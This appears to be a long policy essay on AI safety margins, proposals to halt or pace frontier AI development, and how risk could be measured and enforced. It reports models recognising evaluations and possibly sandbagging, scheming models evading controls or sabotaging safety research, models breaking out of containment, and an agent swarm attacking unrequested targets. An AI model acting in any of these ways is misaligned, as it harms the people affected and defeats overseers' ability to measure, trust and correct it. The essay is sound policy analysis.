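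Anthropic's own policy would probably have coped better than one based only on the calendar. Its six-month interval covered only improvements in elicitation, and a sudden improvement in pretraining should have shown up as a jump in effective compute. This is a good reason to prefer triggers based on measured progress, since a date does not reflect what the company has done since the last test.

Other measures of progress have sped up much less. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It also reports that the trend in METR's "time horizon" sped up by 40% in October 2024. The time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time.

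| Measure of progress | When it sped up | New rate compared with old | How long a six-month margin would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 times | 4.3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 1.9 times | 3.2 months |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times | 26 days |

The table shows three separate accelerations, which happened at different times. A company that based its safety margin on calendar time would have been wrong in each case, by very different amounts.

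Pretraining loss probably does not track danger at all. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time. A safety margin measured in loss would hardly have shrunk.

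Since then the error may have reversed. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report, two broader indexes of ability stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss did not. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use the extra text they generate while working on a problem. If the broader indexes are more accurate, the 26-day figure is much too pessimistic.

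Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which matters both for safety margins and for proposals to use loss to limit the pace of development. A validated capability model would also predict which abilities appear at which level of loss, and there is no established way to do this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had made such predictions.

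Some people doubt that the new rate will last. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would make the fast fall in loss a one-off catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the curve's shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, and notes that the sample of code was small.

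The catch-up explanation is plausible, and it makes the seven-fold figure a poor forecast for 2027. But it doesn't justify a safety margin set in calendar time, because a margin has to hold during the fastest few months as well as on average. If progress tends to stall and then arrive in bursts, a company that bases its margin on the average rate will have too short a margin during the bursts.

### Could better measurement rescue the margin?

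Supporters of safety margins can reply that engineers used them long before they had good theories of materials. Those engineers broke things, recorded the results and set wide margins. AI developers could similarly estimate errors from experience, without first explaining why models acquire their abilities.

Epoch AI already publishes a range with each score on its index. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored about 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. A regulator could apply its threshold to the top of the range rather than to the score itself. But the range covers only the errors that its statistical model includes. If Lorica's two scores come from the same index, as they appear to, OpenAI gained 22 points from reinforcement learning with no improvement in loss. That is about five times the distance from Gemini's score to the top of its range.

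Work on time horizons shows how much a safety margin depends on which errors an analyst counts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-examined METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. METR had treated these times as exact, although some came from only a few attempts and others were informed guesses. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Suppose danger begins when a model can do 40-hour tasks, and a model's measured horizon is 20 hours. An error of that size could put its true horizon at 46 hours, above the danger threshold.

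The rate at which horizons double was much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So researchers can probably say how fast models are advancing on this scale with more confidence than they can say where any model is on it, but a safety margin depends on where the model is.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule requiring models to stay a factor of ten below the danger level would provide much less protection on one part of the scale than on another.

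A regulator could avoid many of these problems by basing its allowance directly on past mistakes. For each earlier model, it would compare the company's score at release with the best score anyone later got from the same model. If it had records for 19 models and the next one was similar in kind, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the next gap would be larger than any before it, so an allowance equal to the largest past gap would be enough 95% of the time. This method would need no theory of AI and no assumption that the gaps follow a bell curve.

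This is probably the best available method, and it would give the Code's phrase about historical accuracy a definite meaning. But to bring the chance down to 1 in 1,000, the regulator would need records for 999 models, and far fewer frontier models exist. The "similar in kind" condition is also hard to meet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Records from before reasoning models would have been a poor guide to the gaps that followed.

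The scatter may also be growing as models become more capable. METR's latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. If the scatter is growing, a margin that was wide enough for last year's models could be too narrow for this year's.

A record of accidental errors also can't show how large a margin is needed for deliberate ones. In November 2026, METR described an investigation of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, which found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart. A model that deliberately underperformed could choose how far to lower its score, though the finding does not show that recent models are doing this.

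Frequent testing is a more reliable improvement. If a company runs quick tests every week during training, a model is less able to advance unnoticed, and a surprising result can trigger slower, more thorough tests. The Code already asks for light tests at set points, which companies may define by time, computing power or stage of development. Frequent testing works better for hacking than for biology, where the most informative trials are still slow.

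### Limiting access, and the price of a wide margin

Engineers who are unsure of an old bridge's strength can set a weight limit, so that they control the load instead of estimating it. An AI company can similarly limit who may use a model, what tools it has and which networks it can reach. These limits are easier to measure than the model's abilities because the company sets them.

If all attackers are equally likely to succeed, vetting users can reduce the risk of misuse by a known proportion even when the model's ability is unknown. Suppose 200 people who want to carry out an attack can use a model, and each has the same unknown chance of succeeding. If vetting reduces the 200 to 2, the expected number of successful attacks falls by 99%, whether each attacker's chance was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. In practice, the most determined and skilful attackers are the most likely to get through the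 vetting, so the real reduction would be smaller.

Limits on access do less to prevent loss of control, because a single copy of a model may be enough to cause it. A weight limit works because a bridge can't increase its own load, whereas models from OpenAI and other companies have already broken out of environments meant to contain them. Access limits, like other safeguards, also fail once outsiders have their own copy of the model. They make most sense as a first stage, in which a few customers use the model under close observation while the company looks for errors in its estimates.

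The right width for a margin also depends on what happens when a model enters it. If the company only has to add filters or watch the model more closely, as with Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, a wide margin is little burden and a rough guess about the scatter is good enough. A company can reasonably set such margins today without a validated capability model, provided it widens them when its estimates prove wrong.

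If the uncertainty is large enough, a safety margin can require a halt to development. In the invented example with a combined standard deviation of 40, keeping the chance of being over the line to 1% would require a margin of 93 points, so the company would have to stop at a score of 7. Keeping it to 0.1% would require a margin of 124 points, which would put the highest permitted score below zero. A regulator who insisted on 0.1% would have to stop development altogether or find some way to reduce the uncertainty first.

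## Should development stop until the science matures?

For some people, stopping altogether is the right policy and not just the by-product of a strict safety margin. They call for a pause that lasts until researchers can show that more capable models would be safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. The worst possible harm is irreversible, so people could not learn from it and try again.
2. Nobody can now show that much more capable systems would be safe.
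3. Researchers can build the missing science without building the dangerous system.
4. Governments can enforce a halt.

The conclusion also depends on what waiting costs, because even an avoidable risk may be worth taking if a halt would cost more.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) base a detailed plan on this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think humanity could probably survive the wars, unemployment and biological attacks that AI might cause. They worry more about loss of control, because if AI permanently disempowered people, nobody could correct the mistake. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that trial and error may not work for systems more powerful than people. The first premise therefore justifies a halt to prevent loss of control much better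 than a halt to prevent blackouts.

Some critics reject that premise. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges regards AI as roughly a normal science, with dangers like those of physics and biology, though perhaps greater. Gyges would manage its risks much as those fields manage theirs. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, thinks that for at least three years AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone. If Decker is right, a halt now would be premature, but a later one might still be necessary. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views in it are independent.

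Hardly anyone claims to be able to show that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, would be safe. Dario Amodei comes closest to denying the second premise. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as saying that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe otherwise. The MIRI researchers would instead stop development until someone persuaded them that safety was achievable.

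Amodei has also denied the third premise, at least for the models of 2023. Nora Belrose denied the fourth in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), arguing that a global pause that achieves its supporters' goals is unlikely.

### When would the halt end?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. Anyone can check whether six months have passed, but there was no particular reason to think the science would mature in that time. More than three and a half years later, nobody has a validated capability model, although nobody halted development in the meantime.

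In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Rather than lasting a fixed period, the ban would be lifted only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed safely and keep the system under control. Companies could continue to train more capable models until they got close to superintelligence, but nobody can say in advance which training run would produce it.

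Scher and colleagues try to solve this problem by limiting the computation used in training. Their draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so developers could not train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

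The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to escape monitoring would produce a model as capable as one trained at the legal limit today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself.

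Lifting the restrictions might require a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Scher and colleagues think meeting these conditions could take decades. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough.

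Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, proposes a pause whose length would depend partly on diplomacy. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume without a deal only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. Even then, it would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China.

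| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | When there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | When alignment research has a long record of success and other safeguards are in place |
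| Lifland | AI research and development in the United States | When developers know with high confidence how to build dangerous AI safely, or if talks with China fail |

### Who would decide that the science is mature?

None of these proposals includes a test an inspector could use to determine whether the science had matured. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a "strong" research field or an "established" consensus.

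A survey could measure consensus. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Negotiators could, for example, require that share to fall below 5%. But a survey would measure opinion, and the record of the 2022 forecasting tournament is a reason not to rely on experts' opinions about extinction.

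A record of successful predictions would be better evidence, because outsiders could check it. Researchers might have to predict a new model's abilities before anyone tested it, or find faults that another team had planted. They might also have to pass the blind test that Wasil and colleagues proposed, in which a developer picks out secretly disobedient models from a set of 100. But during a halt, researchers could run these tests only on models weaker than the ones whose safety is in doubt. The monitored project that Scher and colleagues envisage could help by building slightly more capable models and checking whether the predictions still held, in which case the halt would end gradually.

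Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) distinguishes the abilities to build new systems safely, to judge how risky they are, and to hold back when necessary. A halt requires only the last, but deciding when to end it also requires the ability to judge risk, which today's evaluators lack. The decision to end a halt could therefore be as uncertain as the decision to start one.

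Scher and colleagues would give control of the agreement to an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China and could later add other countries. Those two governments could enforce its decisions, but each would also consider what it could gain by resuming development first. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

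Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government-run project in the United States have a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. A similar international board could judge whether the evidence was good enough and leave governments to decide whether to go ahead. This division of roles would also suit the signatories of the 2025 statement, who asked for both scientific consensus and public support but did not say who should judge either.

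### Should one company stop alone?

Governments may never agree on a halt. In November 2026, writers on AI safety argued about whether a company that thinks the race is reckless should stop on its own. The dispute began with *Against SURA*, an essay by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander uses SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") for the view that companies worried about misaligned AI must stop even if they expect others to continue, that their worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should restrict AI on their own (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

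Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case he wants the most safety-minded companies to be in the lead, and they would lose that lead if they stopped unilaterally. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes this fallback, Plan C. Under this plan, the careful companies would widen their lead as much as possible, pause together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, work on making one system safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up.

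Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends conditional or limited pauses. A company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research. It would move staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off, and would resume training if nobody followed. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams at first, and later work with others to strengthen the definition.

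An invented example shows why the condition matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company keeps its lead, 30% if it stops for good and a rival builds superintelligence first, and 5% if everyone pauses. If the company stops for good, it lowers the risk only if the chance that everyone follows is above 40%:

5*s* + 30(1 − *s*) < 20, so *s* > 0.4,

where *s* is the chance that everyone follows and the other numbers are percentages. Now suppose the company will resume if the others don't follow, and that losing some of its lead raises the risk from 20% to 21%. Replacing the 30 with 21 lowers the required chance to about 6%. A company could think a permanent unilateral stop was a mistake and still have good reason to try a temporary one.

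The result is sensitive to the invented numbers. If the careful company were hardly safer than its rival, with a 28% chance of catastrophe against 30%, even a permanent stop would need only an 8% chance of success. Alexander's case therefore depends heavily on a large difference in safety between companies, which current tests cannot measure well.

Irving thinks it is no easier for a company to promise to pause if others do than to pause first. A company that made such a promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors were doing and why, which Irving thinks companies seldom do. But a company that pauses first has a similar problem, because it must eventually decide whether its competitors have responded. Outsiders also need some way to check that the company has stopped.

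Plan C depends on an even harder judgement, because the careful companies must notice that they have reached the critical point before they pass it. Scher and colleagues reject delaying a pause because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They add that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments must control its use as well as further training. The immaturity of the science is therefore a reason to doubt Plan C as well as to want more time.

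Buterin also objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He argues that any company that considers itself the good side can use the same reasoning to race, so the plan in practice resembles openly nationalist calls for American dominance. Alexander replied that his first choice is a mutual pause involving governments and his second a pause among the most safety-minded companies. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the reply, in which Alexander compares stopping alone to giving up nuclear weapons while one's enemies keep theirs. Pace prefers to compare the careful companies to a militia that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and then restore democracy.

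The nuclear comparison works only in part. Nuclear weapons can deter an attack without being fired, but a superintelligence that its maker could not control would endanger the maker too. A lead in AI development is useful only if the leader can use the extra time to make its systems safe.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for a global pause to fail, but thinks reasonable calls to stop would probably help even then. He also thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they appear. Companies show little sign of making the kind of commitment Irving wants. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and OpenAI's pauses in August were responses to its own security problems.

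### Would researchers have anything to study?

The third premise holds only if researchers can make progress without more capable models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they could not have in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Using those models to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

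Amodei thinks this has changed, and that today's models provide almost endless insight into how training goes wrong. He believes another year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He wants to gain that time by slowing progress without halting it.

His argument against the 2023 letter therefore now supports using the models that already exist. Supporters of continued development would need to say which experiments require a more capable model, and why the results would be worth the added danger. Saying that next year's models will be more informative is not enough, because they could say that every year, including the year before someone builds a model that nobody can control.

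Some useful experiments do require new training, including the work on filtered training data cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The draft agreement would prevent anyone from training a model from scratch on filtered data at the scale of today's frontier models. Its restrictions on algorithms might also cover safety research, because a better understanding of how models work can help people build more capable ones. Scher and colleagues want to keep the restrictions narrow, but inspectors would have to decide which work counts as safety research.

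Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time researchers need. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with the research, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI to solve alignment quickly an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be able to solve the hardest problems, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to use. Nobody has shown how fast alignment research would progress during a halt, so estimates of one year and of several decades are both guesses.

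### Could anyone enforce a halt?

Decker argues that if the leading AI companies paused, trailing ones would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This is a good objection to a unilateral pause but a weak objection to a mutual one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander imagines a supporter of a mutual US-China pause whose opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter accepts that China might refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat, and would rather debate those dangers.

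Scher and colleagues would check compliance by tracking AI chips, which are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them. Intelligence agencies and police would find the existing chips, and inspectors would follow new ones from the factory. Any computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000. Running at half speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, they would take about four years to reach the limit beyond which training would be banned.

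A group that hid 1,600 chips, however, could reach the training limit in about two weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to find nearly all large stocks of chips, and a limit of 16 chips would also bring many university laboratories under supervision. Restrictions on research would be even harder to verify, since a new algorithm can be written down in a notebook. Scher and colleagues hope to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

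Belrose objects that even if governments could enforce a global pause, the powers they would need would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it, but if it is far off, governments would acquire the new powers long before they prevented anything.

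Some opponents of further development have gone to court instead of waiting for a treaty. Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models, relying on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings about the technology. Even if they won, an order against five American companies would not bind developers in China, so it would resemble a unilateral pause.

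### What would a halt cost?

A halt would delay any benefits of more capable models. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which would reduce the loss but not remove it.

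Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, thinks people worry far too much about overregulating AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she writes that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. As a rough test of this claim, suppose advanced AI would prevent a third of the 60 million or so deaths that occur each year. Each year that a halt delayed it would then mean 20 million more deaths, about 0.25% of the people now alive. To save more lives than were lost to the delay, a halt would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points for each year it lasted.

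| Chance of extinction without a halt | Longest halt that could be worthwhile, if it removed all the risk |
|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median, 2022) | About 18 months |
| 3% (AI experts' median, 2022) | 12 years |
| 10% (used by Scher and colleagues) | 40 years |

The calculation counts only people alive today. Including future generations would justify a much longer halt, and so would a smaller or later medical benefit. In practice, though, a halt would remove only part of the risk. Grace's claim is persuasive if one accepts the 10% figure, but a reader who trusts the superforecasters has good reason to worry about too much regulation as well as too little.

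A halt would do much more harm if it never ended. Matthew Barnett makes this point in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) and considers such a pause somewhat plausible. He distinguishes moratoriums that later became indefinite bans from those that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the voluntary halt to some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and the 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. If never building advanced AI were half as bad as extinction, a 2% chance of a permanent halt would cancel out a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk.

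Grace thinks an extremely long halt is unlikely, though she admits she may be missing something. She compares worrying about one to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames, for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will probably remember to return to it.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, gives an economic reason to doubt this. On this pseudonymous author's account, investment momentum drives much of today's progress, and a pause would probably destroy it. Only the long-run improvement of computer chips would then remain. But this improvement would make restarting cheaper each year. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $31 million after a decade. Lost investment could slow the return to AI development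 considerably, but it is a weak reason to expect that nobody would ever return.

A legal ban could last longer than a loss of investment, because someone would have to repeal it. If ending the halt required a condition such as "broad scientific consensus", it would continue for as long as experts disagreed. Negotiators could reduce the risk of an accidental permanent ban by making the halt expire after, say, five years unless the parties renewed it. But the halt could then lapse because of a political quarrel, even if the science had not matured any further.

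## Can limits on the pace of development replace a safety case?

Whoever imposes a halt must later decide when to end it. Pacing, which slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, might avoid or at least postpone that decision. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written about a week later, describes two kinds of rule. One allows a company to proceed only when auditors accept its safety case. The other applies a fixed limit to every company, whether or not anyone can assess the risk. This limit might cap the share of computing power that a company spends on research.

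### The case against waiting for auditors

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises the first design. To deploy a model, a company would have to argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

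Westover thinks that even if auditors had a magic box that showed whether deploying a model would directly cause harm, it would be a mistake to slow down only when the box gave a warning. Spies could steal a model that its maker had judged too dangerous to deploy, or the recipe for making it, and use it without safeguards. The warning might also come too late. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge, which is unwise even for a driver who knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected.

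A late stop would also be harder to coordinate. Rivals have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop once the situation is dangerous, but they can see the sacrifice it makes by slowing down now. If approval depends on a model causing no harm, companies may avoid releasing their models or testing them on tasks where they might misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

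These objections apply mainly to a rule that covers only deployment. A broader rule could also require approval for training and internal use, and auditors could refuse approval to a company with poor security. But it would not answer Westover's other main objection, that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies would carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. Outside reviewers spent months on DeepMind's scheming case, which suggests how hard the auditors' job would be.

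If auditors are strict, companies are unlikely to produce a safety case that satisfies them. A high-assurance safety case would have to show that the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control is very low, perhaps 0.25% over the company's lifetime. Ryan Greenblatt's doubts about security and scheming, mentioned earlier, concern cases of this kind. On security, the company would have to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, which RAND considers currently impossible.

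The risk from scheming would also be hard to reduce enough. Suppose research goes unusually well and reduces the probability that a model is scheming to 3%. To reduce the risk of a catastrophe from scheming to 0.25%, the company would still need controls that stop eleven of every twelve scheming models from causing one, and good evidence that the controls work. A model that outperformed top human experts at almost everything would probably also be good at evading controls. Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety research, but the company would first have to show that they were not sabotaging it.

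If no company can meet the standard, strictly enforcing it would halt development, potentially for years. A company would probably not stop voluntarily while its rivals continued, and one that considered itself more careful than its rivals might believe it ought to continue. A law could require companies to stop, but they would then have a strong incentive to press for a weaker standard or more lenient auditors.

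### The case for approving each model separately

The AI Futures Project, which published Westover's essay, nevertheless thinks limits based on assessed risk would be the best regime if governments could run it well. One reason is that a fixed limit may slow development at the wrong time. Suppose the early stage of AI automating its own research would take 12 months and the later stage two. A rule that halved the speed of progress would add 12 months to the early stage but only two to the later one. Extra time is more valuable in the later stage, when the risk is higher and more capable AI systems can help with safety research.

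Assessors can also respond to a particular fault. If a company catches its model trying to pass hidden aims on to its successor, the company should withdraw the model and fix the problem, whereas a limit on computing power would only slow the company down. A company that must keep its assessed risk down also has a reason to choose a safer design even if that design needs ten times as much computing power, while a fixed limit would apply regardless of the added safety.

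The AI Futures Project suggests a rule of this kind that would cap the existential risk each company could create, for example at 1% per month. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from everything the company was about to do, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. Because the estimates would cover training and internal use, the rule answers Westover's objection that auditors would look only at deployments.

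The 1% monthly limit for each company comes from an illustration. In it, assessors expect it to take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75%, and think regulation could reduce it to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The group calls this limit enormously high. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

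Under a monthly cap, the total risk can also grow as development takes longer. If regulation stretched the 18 months to 30 and the companies stayed at the cap throughout, the total risk would rise to about 60%. The government would have to lower the cap as development slowed, or the slowdown could increase the risk.

A limit on monthly risk depends above all on assessors being able to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk. Suppose the limit is 1% and three assessors have equal weight. If two of them estimate the risk at 0.2% and the third says 2%, the average is 0.8% and the company may proceed. If the third says 3%, the average is 1.1% and it may not. The decision then depends on the most worried assessor, so companies and governments would fight over who got the job. The outside reports on AI companies' risks that the AI Futures Project cites contain no such estimates. A company could also satisfy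 the assessors every month while neglecting the long-term research that later models would need.

Westover and Lifland disagree less than they seem to. Westover objects to relying on safety cases now, and wants a slowdown to begin first and the science of risk assessment to develop during it. Lifland accepts that the government should be able to block training and releases, even though its decisions would be contested, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

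### Limits on computing power

Introducing a fixed limit requires much less evidence than making a safety case. Westover argues that the break-in at Hugging Face and other security failures already show that development at maximum speed is unsafe. This claim is far weaker and easier to defend than a claim that a particular model is safe or dangerous.

The simplest option from the AI Futures Project, which the group sees as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps to itself. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers. Auditors would have to check what the chips were doing, but would not have to judge how dangerous any model was. A company could still generate training data in advance, and its engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

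Another option would let training continue with less computing power. A company would spend at least 70% of its computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The company could keep earning revenue, but it might get around the limit by paying another firm to generate training data with the company's own models, or by training new models on customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both and have auditors inside the companies check compliance.

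The safety share is harder to police, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then pay the full cost while sharing the benefit with its competitors. But publication could also make the safety research less useful, since companies would avoid using their secret production code in it. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities.

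Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write the definition that any such cap would need. They want a rule that slows progress, that companies can't evade by relabeling their work, and that is simple enough for reasonable experts to usually agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three criteria, but would leave no room for safety research or serving customers. They therefore allow exceptions but count doubtful cases as capabilities work. They also largely ignore activities that use little computing power, which could let through an important idea that needs only small experiments.

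A percentage cap also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. Suppose a company cuts the share of its computing power it uses for capabilities research from 50% to 5%. If its total computing power triples every year, that research will have as much computing power as before in about two years. One of Westover's alternatives avoids this by capping research at 10% of what the company was spending on computing power at the end of 2026, though better algorithms would still allow more progress under the cap.

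Under limits on computing power, auditors check what a company's chips are doing instead of whether a model is dangerous. They can look this up in the company's records, even if the categories of chip use are blurred. Companies have also begun to publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents.

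But the government would still have to choose when to impose the limits. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing would be worthwhile by the time AI can fully automate coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start now. As with Westover's cliff, if a government waited for agreement that AI could fully automate coding, AI might already have passed more dangerous levels of capability.

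### Making new models wait

Amodei's proposals concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their more capable successors. In September, he wrote that this had been making progress drastically faster since about the summer. He was also worried by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

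He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China. Under the September plan, companies would take "adequate time" to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. That plan was closer to approval by safety case than to a fixed limit.

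In the November essay, as Lifland quotes it, Amodei adds a suggested wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He also wants the government to be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, so he would combine a fixed limit with case-by-case approval.

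Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the median effect of each wait if companies applied it to every improvement in their AI models.

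| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
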